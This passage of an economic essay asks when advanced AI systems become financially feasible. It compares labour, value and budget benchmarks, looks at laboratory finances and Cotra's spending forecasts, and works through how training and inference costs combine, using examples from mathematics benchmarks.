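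Results for newer models are mixed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an adapted version of GDPval. Astra did better than Sol on the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard, passing 42.6 percent of them compared with Sol's 30.3 percent. Those tasks come from 55 sub-industries but have no prices attached.

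All the priced benchmarks consist of jobs that a person has done or could do, valued at roughly what a person would charge. A system that completed every project in the Remote Labor Index would score $143,991 on the index's "dollars earned" measure, even if it could also design a drug worth billions. These benchmarks can show that AI is beginning to do work that clients pay for, but not how much more it might be worth on problems that people can't solve.

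### More code, fewer extra releases

Software development provides some of the best evidence on whether cheap AI output turns into something people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the chance that the comparison developer was also using AI privately.

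The tools fall into three generations: programs that complete a line of code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own until a task is finished. Developers who had adopted all three made 180 percent more commits, which are saved batches of related changes, and lines of code rose about seventeenfold. But these developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

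Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains, such as reviewing the code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let A be the amount of AI-written code and H the amount of human effort at the next stage, both set to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, output is:

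(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by only 21 percent. Even unlimited AI-written code would raise it by at most 26 percent, because people can review only a limited amount of code.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at the use of new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen overall since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which.

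These results suggest that the volume of AI output is a poor measure of its value, but the tools may still pass the value benchmark. If a company's releases bring in $300,000 a year per developer, a 30 percent increase in releases would be worth up to $90,000, far more than a $5,000 subscription. The gain would be that large only if the extra releases were nearly as useful as the earlier ones, which the marketplace figures make doubtful, but they could be worth much less and still cover the cost. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for some of the benefit.

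### Company earnings

A survey by the consulting firm McKinsey suggests that companies are writing more of their own software. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that 32 percent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding agents. The survey of 1,719 people ran in May and June 2026.

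Eighty percent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37 percent attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although AI use had spread. About 6 percent of respondents described the effect as significant and put it at 5 percent of earnings or more.

Both figures are self-reported, so the gap between them could partly reflect people overestimating how much AI helps them. But AI can also produce real gains that a survey of profits would miss. An employee who finishes early may not take on more work, and a company that cuts its costs may have to lower its prices too, which passes the benefit to customers.

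Around a fifth of respondents said the running costs of AI had limited their use of it. Some uses may not have been worth the price to those organisations, though a fixed budget could also explain the limit. Most respondents still expected their organisations to invest more in AI. This is consistent with spending that depends on hoped-for value, so disappointing profits need not stop investment for some time.

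### What the laboratories earn

Revenue is the clearest sign that customers expect AI to be worth its price. *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that annualised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI had reached tens of billions of dollars by May 2026. This was roughly $14 million per employee at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the world's largest public companies.

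Annualised revenue is a projection that scales sales from a recent month or quarter up to a full year. It can be well above what a fast-growing company has received, and it will prove too high if customers leave. Revenue also includes purchases by companies that are still experimenting and may decide the tools aren't worth keeping. The laboratories also spend heavily on computing, so their revenue isn't a measure of profit.

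Revenue can also greatly understate what users gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026, up 54 percent in a year. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. Economists often estimate it by asking people how much money they would want to give up a service, so these estimates are less reliable than sales figures, but a large surplus is plausible for products that many people use for free.

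Competition and business strategy also affect revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. The gap in value to users may be smaller, because some of these companies let anyone download and run their models, and may then earn nothing from work that is valuable to the user.

### Use inside the laboratories

When a laboratory uses its own agents for AI research, it doesn't sell their work, so the work has no market price. The cost is easier to identify because it is the revenue the chips could have earned from customers. If that is $1 million a day, 30 days of research costs $30 million in lost sales. If the agents find a method that makes the next $1 billion training run 10 percent cheaper, their work is worth $100 million to the laboratory. It therefore passes the value benchmark, even though no customer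 has paid for it and the accounts for that month show only lower revenue.

The laboratory's choice gives a rough lower limit on the value it expects from the research. If it gives up $30 million of sales, and those sales would have added few other costs, it presumably hopes to gain at least that much. An outsider who knew how the laboratory divided its chips could infer this limit, but not whether the research had worked.

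High revenue per employee at Anthropic and OpenAI is weak evidence of the value of using AI internally. Epoch AI suggests it could reflect productivity gains from AI, but both companies also rely on enormous numbers of chips, which can bring in revenue without many employees, and sales at a young company can easily grow faster than its staff. The gains may also be limited if agents propose experiments faster than researchers can judge them or the available chips can run them. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, so the size of this effect in AI research is uncertain.

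Some of the value a laboratory gets from using its agents internally is business taken from competitors. If the agents help it release a model three months early, it may win $3 billion of business that would otherwise have gone to a rival. The early release is worth $3 billion to the laboratory but much less to society, since most of those customers would have bought a similar model anyway. The rival has the same reason to use its own agents, and neither laboratory needs an outside buyer for its most capable system.

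## Affordable within a developer's or a state's budget

A laboratory that needs no outside buyer for its most capable system still needs money to build it. Under the budget benchmark, a system is affordable if at least one actor with the skill to build it can raise that money, whether or not the system ever earns it back. As an inequality:

max B ≥ K

Here K is everything the project must spend before the system works, and B is the most that a given actor can raise for it. The maximum covers only actors who know how to build the system, so the system is affordable if at least one of them can raise K. Suppose K is $10 billion and three laboratories know how to build the system. If they can raise $2 billion, $6 billion and $12 billion, the system is affordable because of the third. If the third goes bankrupt, the system is no longer affordable, since the other two can raise only $8 billion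 even together.

This is usually the easiest of the three benchmarks to meet, because the system doesn't have to be cheaper than a worker or worth its price. A government might fund a system for prestige, or investors might fund one because they misjudged it, even if it fails both other tests. But a system that cost $50 trillion and was worth $100 trillion would pass the value benchmark and fail this one, because nobody could pay for it.

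The budget benchmark also fits Carlsmith's wording most closely, since a project can be feasible without making a profit. If the capability premise required profit, it would include a strong reason to build the system and so duplicate part of the incentives premise.

### Cotra's spending path

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which Carlsmith cites among the grounds for his 65 percent, includes a forecast of budgets. Cotra first estimated how much computing it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. She then forecast when developers could obtain that much, using three inputs that *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists as hardware prices, algorithmic efficiency and willingness to spend. Better algorithms reduce the computing required. The other two inputs determine how much computing the largest training run contains:

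computing = dollars spent × operations per dollar

In Cotra's main forecast, the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. That cost doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the output of the world's largest economy, then grows only as fast as that economy. Meanwhile, the price of computing halves every two and a half years.

By 2040, spending on the largest run would therefore be about 180 times its 2025 level and computing would be 64 times cheaper, so the run would use nearly 12,000 times as much computing. Higher spending contributes more to this growth than cheaper computing does until spending reaches the ceiling, in about 2042 if US output grows by 3 percent a year. After that, most of the growth comes from cheaper computing. By 2070, computing would be about 260,000 times cheaper than in 2025, while spending would have risen only about 900-fold.

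Budgets still make a large difference to when transformative AI arrives. If spending on the largest training run stayed at $1 billion, that run would use only as much computing in 2070 as Cotra projects for about 2048. Someone who accepts the rest of her model but expects investors to lose interest should therefore expect transformative AI much later than she does.

Cotra's spending forecast uses developers' "willingness" to spend, which combines what they can raise with what they want to spend. A company able to spend $100 billion on a training run might choose to spend $1 billion. Her forecast therefore partly reflects incentives, so her probabilities don't correspond exactly to the capability premise when "financially feasible" means within a developer's or a state's budget.

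Developers' total spending on computing has since grown much faster than Cotra's path, which rises by about 41 percent a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing at $50 billion for 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

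These totals also include experiments and serving customers, while Cotra forecast the cost of a single training run, so they don't prove her forecast was too low. But a run that used a tenth of OpenAI's 2026 total would cost $5 billion, which her forecast, adjusted for inflation, doesn't reach until about 2029. In 2022 she had become somewhat less confident that anyone would pay for a $1 billion run by 2025.

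Forecasters in a 2022 tournament were even more cautious. The superforecasters, who had strong records in earlier contests, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive training run by 2024, with spending then doubling about every eight years. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent $4.1 billion on training compute in 2025. The tournament forecast was too low unless Anthropic's largest run accounted for less than 1 percent of that spending.

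### One percent of national output

Cotra based her ceiling on large public projects such as the Manhattan Project. Share of national output is a better measure than dollars for comparing such projects, because economies grow and money loses value. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion over about four years, when the United States produced roughly $200 billion a year. That is about 1 percent of one year's output, which today would be about $300 billion.

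The 1 percent ceiling is a guess about how much a country would spend on one project, and an emergency could raise it. The United States spent more than a third of its output on the military at the height of the Second World War. In peacetime, though, 1 percent is generous. A country that paid for a run of that size every year would spend about four times the share of output that the Manhattan Project took in an average year.

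The combined capital expenditure of four private companies has already passed 1 percent of US output. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, which is more than 2 percent of US output. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

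This spending shows that companies can devote a larger share of a rich country's output to computing than Cotra allowed for one run, without a war or a government programme. But most of the money buys chips, buildings and power equipment that will last for years and do many jobs besides training, so it isn't evidence that a single run could cost 2 percent of output.

Such growth can't continue for long. If the largest training run had cost $1 billion in 2025 and tripled in cost every year, it would reach Cotra's ceiling in about 2030, twelve years ahead of her path. But AI capital spending worldwide is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that accelerating the production of computing further would require drastic changes in the economy. Faster spending now may make an APS system affordable earlier, but leaves less room for spending to grow later.

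### The final run and the research behind it

The final training run produces the model that a developer releases. Before that run, researchers prepare data, train smaller models to compare methods, and start runs that fail. They may also train several large models before one is good enough. In a hypothetical project, the final run might cost $2 billion, experiments $5 billion, failed runs $1 billion, and staff and data another $2 billion. K would then be $10 billion for the first developer, five times the cost of the final run.

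A later developer might need to spend much less than the first. If the first developer has published its methods, or the later one hires researchers from the first, the later one may be able to skip most of the $5 billion of experiments. A group that steals the finished model doesn't pay even for the final training run. The cost of building a system therefore depends partly on how much others have already learned, and it can fall even if chips get no cheaper or faster.

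Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides its computing between training, research and serving customers, but its accounts put an upper limit on the cost of a training run. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. The computing for a run that began and finished in those six months can't have cost more than the remaining $6.57 billion. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use together cost at least $5.93 billion. A single run probably cost far less, because that figure covers all of Anthropic's models and experiments.

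Hardware costs give a rough idea of what larger runs would cost. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI. If we spread the up-front cost evenly over five years, the centre costs $8.5 billion a year, and a three-month run that uses all of it costs about $2.1 billion. For rented hardware, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once it receives the full capacity of Nvidia chips, or about $9.3 billion for three months.

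Renting makes a big difference to the budget benchmark. A developer that can rent the gigawatt centre for three months needs a few billion dollars, but one that has to build it needs $38 billion before it can start. The developer can use or sell the hardware afterwards, but someone must still advance the money. When nobody has spare chips to rent out, K is closer to the cost of building.

### Where the money comes from

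The largest technology companies can pay for much of their computing with cash from their operations, but they now have little left over. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $498 billion in cash from operations, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

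Companies can spend beyond that limit by borrowing, but only while lenders trust them to repay. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the same four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre companies could make $1,163 billion of capital expenditure in 2027 and spend about $163 billion more than they take in.

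A young company can borrow too if a stronger one shares the risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion to AI chips for Anthropic. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from the chip sale, can take over the lease or arrange to sell the chips. Broadcom must then cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

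Broadcom's promise makes the borrowing cheaper. The largest protected part of the debt, $24 billion, carries 5.75 percent interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion carries 8.5 percent. At the higher rate, interest on the $24 billion would be $660 million a year more. The promise itself saves less than that, because some of the difference in rates comes from the protected lenders also being repaid first.

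Google gives similar support to the data centres that will house the chips, for which developers have borrowed another $15.2 billion. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced the wider building programme in November 2025. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. The case is good evidence that a developer's budget can be much larger than its own savings. It is weaker evidence that a developer could finance a project ten times the size, because Broadcom and Google can't guarantee unlimited debts, and a fall in demand for AI would hurt them as well as Anthropic.

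Money raised by selling shares depends even more directly on expectations. In early October 2026, prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By November, after a company briefing and a fall in technology shares, they were discussing $1.2–1.3 trillion. Selling 5 percent of the company would raise $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation but $60 billion at $1.2 trillion. A project that needed $80 billion from such a sale would have become unaffordable in about a month, even though its cost had not changed.

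Investors can also punish companies for spending too much. Four large technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays reporting by the *Financial Times*. The fall means the companies raise less money from each new share they sell, and it may persuade managers to spend less, though it doesn't reduce the cash the companies already have.

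### How long losses can continue

A developer can keep losing money as long as it has cash or people willing to supply more. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on track to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80 percent above OpenAI's forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026) reports that OpenAI had over $100 billion of cash at the end of September 2026. That would last about two and a half years at $40 billion a year.

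OpenAI's longer-term plans are larger. In February 2026 it told investors that its computing would cost around $600 billion, and by July the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). It projected a total cash burn of $278 billion, far more than it had in the bank, so it will need to raise money. Its latest attempt has been difficult. It cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and had reportedly raised only about $15 billion.

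Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its stock market listing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and the listing raised another $81.3 billion.

Anthropic has signed computing deals worth roughly $800 billion in total. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can leave some of these contracts early but must pay for others whether it uses the chips or not, while its customers can leave at any time. A developer may therefore have much less to spend on a new project than its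 bank balance suggests.

Under the budget benchmark, the money only has to last until the system is finished. If a laboratory spends its last dollar finishing an APS system and then collapses, the system was still financially feasible, and the laboratory's creditors could sell the model to someone else.

### State backing

A government can raise money through taxes and borrowing without promising anyone a profit. It can build a system itself, or guarantee a developer's debts as Broadcom and Google do. It can also agree in advance to buy the system's output, which gives lenders a reliable source of repayment. A state that thought its security was at stake might support a laboratory that investors had abandoned, so the end of private funding wouldn't necessarily make an APS system unaffordable.

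The $700 billion training run at the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates would cost the United States about 2 percent of a year's output, or less than 1 percent a year if the government spread the cost over three years. The total is more than twice Cotra's ceiling for a single run, but a government that considered the project vital could probably raise it. No company today could easily pay for it alone.

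But money doesn't guarantee access to skill or chips. US rules prevent companies from selling the most advanced chips to China, although Chinese firms can still use them remotely. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in northern China, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A state that can't buy enough good chips has to use more inferior ones or build its own factories, and its K may be several times higher than an American company's.

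### A $50 billion system

Suppose that building the first APS system would cost $50 billion over two years, including research, failed runs and the final run. Its owner expects to earn back only $20 billion, so the system fails the value benchmark. It also fails the labour benchmark, because each hour of its work costs more than the best human expert would charge. The table shows who could afford to build it, using 2026 spending and cash figures for the real companies.

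| Possible builder | Burden of $25 billion a year | Could it build the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta | Between about a tenth and a fifth of the company's capital spending | Yes, if its owners accept the loss |
| OpenAI or Anthropic | The full $50 billion is half its cash or less, but much of that cash may be needed elsewhere | Probably |
| United States | Less than 0.1 percent of national output | Yes, by funding a company with the skill |
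| China | Between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of national output | It has the money but might lack the chips |
| A country that produces $500 billion a year | 5 percent of national output | No, except perhaps in an emergency |
| A manufacturer that can invest $3 billion a year | More than eight times its investment budget | No |
| A university with a $5 billion budget | Five times its whole budget | No |

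Half a dozen companies and one or two states could pay for the system, but almost nobody else could. It still meets the budget benchmark, and it would even if only the United States could pay for it. "It is financially feasible to build APS systems" would then be true in the sense that someone could afford to build one, though a typical company or country could not.

The same sentence would probably mislead in ordinary business English, where a manager who hears that a technology is financially feasible expects firms like her own to be able to afford it. A forecaster can avoid the confusion by naming the payer and the amount, for example by estimating the probability that at least one company or state will be able to pay the cost of an APS system by 2070. The number of actors who can pay is a separate quantity, which Carlsmith treats as a risk factor.

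Whether a system is affordable can also change from year to year. If investors lost confidence in AI and governments showed no interest, the private budgets in the table could all shrink at once, and a system that was affordable in 2026 might not be in 2028. Under the budget benchmark, the most natural reading of "become financially feasible by 2070" is that the system is affordable at some point before the deadline, because an actor who has the money for only two years can finish the system in that time.

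## Why the cost of running a system counts as well as the cost of training it

An actor that can barely afford to build an APS system may have no money left to run it, and a system that isn't running can't do work or seek power. If the cost clause is meant to cover systems in use, it therefore has to include both the training cost and the inference cost, which the owner pays again with every task.

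### The cost equation

If each attempt costs c to run and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, the cost per completed task is (c + v)/p, as in the value benchmark but with checking as a separate term. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expression without v. When p is zero the cost is infinite, which they take to mean that the task is infeasible for that model.

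To include the training cost, F, the owner can spread it evenly over the N tasks that the model completes in its lifetime:

total cost per completed task = F/N + (c + v)/p

Take a model that costs $1 billion to train. Each attempt costs $20 to run and $10 to check, and half the attempts succeed.

| | One billion tasks | One million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training, F/N | $1 | $1,000 |
| Running and checking, (c + v)/p | $60 | $60 |
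| Total | $61 | $1,060 |

If a person would charge $400 for the task, the model meets the labour benchmark with heavy use but not with light use. Halving the training cost would save 50 cents a task with heavy use and $500 a task with light use. Training and running contribute equally to the cost per task when the model does about 17 million tasks.

Once the model exists, however, the owner has spent the $1 billion. Another task costs only $60, so an owner who values the result at $400 should run the model even if it will never earn back its training cost. F/N matters to someone deciding whether to build the system, but after that (c + v)/p determines how much anyone uses it.

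For popular models, N is enormous. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that the number of operations in a single inference is roughly the square root of the number used in training. For a language model, a single inference produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. By this rule, a model trained with 10^26 operations needs about 10^13 for each token, so running it takes more computing than training it did after about ten trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites Google's claim to process 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products. At that rate, ten trillion tokens would take less than three hours, though Google presumably uses much smaller models for most of them. By contrast, a state that trained a system for a few decisive military tasks would spend nearly all of the system's budget on training.

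### Hard tasks and unreliable checks

The formula holds only if each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. When tasks differ in difficulty, a failure suggests that the task is hard. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the example of an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose success rate per attempt averaged 27 percent across 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96 percent of them within ten attempts. Its success rates on the individual problems imply only 61 percent, because it almost never solved 44 of them.

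Such variation raises the average cost. Suppose the model in the table succeeds 90 percent of the time on half its tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. The average of p is still 0.5, but an easy task costs $33 and a hard one costs $300, so the average cost is $167 instead of $60. If the model can never complete some of the tasks, the owner needs a rule for when to give up.

The check also has to be reliable. Suppose a model solves a task on 5 percent of its attempts, and a test accepts every correct answer but also 10 percent of wrong ones. The test accepts about one answer in seven, and only about a third of those are correct. At $30 an attempt, an owner who stops at the first accepted answer spends about $207 on average and usually gets a wrong one. Allowing more attempts doesn't help, because the owner can't tell which of the accepted answers are right.

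In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed the usual tests for simple programming tasks and ran them through a much more thorough set. The programs from weaker models turned out to be faulty more often than those from stronger models, so some weak models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. When the researchers included a penalty for each faulty program, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Automatic proof checkers don't let faulty answers through in this way, because they accept only valid proofs.

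### Capability that depends on the running budget

In late 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They generally do better when the chain is longer, so a developer can now buy some capability during training and some each time the model runs (inference). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared training to sending an employee through university, which helps with every later job, and inference to giving the employee more time on one job. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that a shift towards inference may make the first human-level systems more expensive and reduce the number of copies a developer can run at once.

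In the cost equation, p therefore depends on c. Suppose a model never completes a certain task on a budget of $20 per attempt but, with no change to the model itself, succeeds half the time on a budget of $500. If checking each attempt costs another $10, the cost per completed task is infinite at the lower budget and $1,020 at the higher one.

Whether a reasoning model outperforms the best humans, as an APS system must, may depend on how much is spent on running it. An APS system is therefore a model together with a budget for running it. If a model can plan better than the best generals only when each plan costs $100,000 to produce, an actor that can afford only $100 a plan doesn't have an APS system in any useful sense, even though it has the same model.

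A model that costs more per attempt can still cost less per completed task. In early 2025, Erol and colleagues compared OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1, with the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. On two-digit addition, o1 cost about eight times as much per correct answer. On problems from a difficult school mathematics contest, a correct answer cost $2.85 with o1 and $14.01 with GPT-4o, with a human expert taking over wherever that was cheaper. Both models are now old, but it is still true that extra reasoning wastes money on tasks the model would have completed anyway and saves money when it prevents enough failures.

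First Proof (2026), which tests AI on research mathematics, provides a more recent comparison. GPT-6 Astra, given ten problems directly, solved seven for a total of $36, or about $5 per solved problem. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, or about $210 per solved problem. The two extra solutions increased the running cost by over $900 each.

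The comparison changes once it includes the cost of checking. Thirty experts spent two days grading at most fifty answers. If their time was worth $100 an hour and they worked eight-hour days, checking cost about $960 per answer. A correct solution then cost about $1,380 from Astra alone and $1,280 from ProofCouncil, so ProofCouncil was slightly cheaper overall despite costing fifty times as much to run. Ten problems are too few to establish the difference, and the experts also judged writing and citations. But when people must check the answers, spending more to run a system that makes fewer mistakes can be worthwhile.

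### How far running can replace training

A developer may be able to spend less on training a model and make up for the lost capability by running it for longer. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the size of this tradeoff from five techniques. They thought that on most language tasks, a developer could use about ten times less computing for training in return for ten to a hundred times more at each use. Where a computer can easily check the answer, as with formal proofs, they thought training could use 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing in return for 100,000 to a million times more at each use. They expected few economically important tasks to be of this kind.

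More recent data suggest a similar rate for ordinary tasks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared groups of models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with a tenth of the computation needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the ratio is about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. Each token also takes less computation on a smaller model, so the true increase may be lower still. The models also differed in age and design, so this is a rough estimate.

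Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on N. Suppose a developer could train the $1 billion model for $100 million instead, but each attempt would then cost $280 to run instead of $20. Running and checking would cost $580 per completed task. The total cost per task would fall from $1,060 to $680 over a million tasks, but rise from $61 to $580 over a billion. The cheaper model costs less overall below about 1.7 million tasks. An actor that can raise only $500 million would have to choose the cheaper model, so it could build the system but would pay more to use it.

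Developers that expect heavy use have reason instead to spend more on training to make each use cheaper. The 2022 Chinchilla rule gives the model size that performs best for a fixed amount of training computing. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) found that a developer planning repeated attempts at each task should train a smaller model on more data than that rule recommends. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, if ten times as much training computing cuts inference computing to a tenth, total computing is lowest when a developer spends equally on both. At Ruiloba Portilla's ratio of 14, the same method assigns about 55 percent of total computing to training. So even a developer that plans perfectly should expect running costs of the same order as its training costs.

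Running a model for longer can substitute for training only within limits. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training score higher at any given number of tokens. The limits also vary by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much computing as the other. On a scientific programming test, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on a test of customer-service conversations the smaller one gained more. An actor that can't afford a large training run therefore can't compensate indefinitely by running a weak model for longer, especially on the harder tasks that matter for APS systems.

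Researchers know less about the trade-off between inference and reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that produces reasoning models. Ord compared two of OpenAI's charts. A hundred times more inference raised a contest score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* questions how much this comparison shows, because the charts contain few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes.

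### Sixty-eight open problems

Tests with a fixed budget can show how much of a model's ability depends on money, particularly when its answers can be checked reliably. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

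Using Lean makes v almost zero but raises c, because the model must turn its argument into code. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

In the main test, each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at roughly $10,000. The cost equation gives the same figure when an attempt costs about $300, checking is free and p is about 3 percent.

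They also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
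| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and solved none of them. The $10,000 average is therefore a poor guide to the cost of any particular problem. Someone who wanted problem 74 solved could expect to pay about $160, but nobody knows what sum, if any, would get Astra to solve one of those 56. The extra attempts also differed in both budget and number, so they can't separate the effect of longer attempts from the effect of retrying.

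Problem 1 is the clearest case of a task that was possible but, under the test's limit, not financially feasible. It dates from 1931, and Astra disproved Erdős's conjecture during the main test. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software had measured its spending at the prices of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices turned out to be about twice as high. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of the disproof as $405, which was over the limit, and removed it from the score. (The failed attempts had likewise used $545 to $572 each, so the main test really cost about $37,000, compared with the $20,000 it would have cost under the intended limit.)

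The model and the disproof stayed the same when the price changed. A single success at any price shows that a task is possible, but whether it is affordable depends on the limit someone sets. Similarly, a laboratory testing for dangerous capabilities with a limit of $300 an attempt might conclude that a model couldn't design a certain weapon, when a state willing to pay $1,000 could get the design from the same model.

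Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026. Many came from over 700 proofs that OpenAI had released that month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the unreleased model that produced those proofs solved at least 372 of 4,000 problems. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by OpenAI's public models.

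If that average covers only the successes, it corresponds to c and has not been divided by p. If failures used as much computing as successes, each solution took about 32 hours' worth. OpenAI has published no data on the problems its model failed to solve, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

### List price and the cost of serving

The dollar figures for FrontierMath Erdős use list prices, which are what OpenAI charges its customers. OpenAI's own cost of serving the same attempts, which covers chips, electricity and data centres, was different. Astra's list price is about twice Sol's, but this doesn't show that Astra costs twice as much to serve, since OpenAI may have expected customers to pay more for a better model.

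The cost of serving a model depends heavily on how many people use the chips at once. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, and a single reading can serve many users. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. In its basic calculation, the rack's output rises with the number of simultaneous users up to about 870. With a tenth as many users, the rack produces about a seventh as many tokens, so each token costs about seven times as much.

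Long inputs raise the cost too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of these and similar chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000, which are typical of agents working on large programming projects. A customer who pays a fixed price per token doesn't see these differences.

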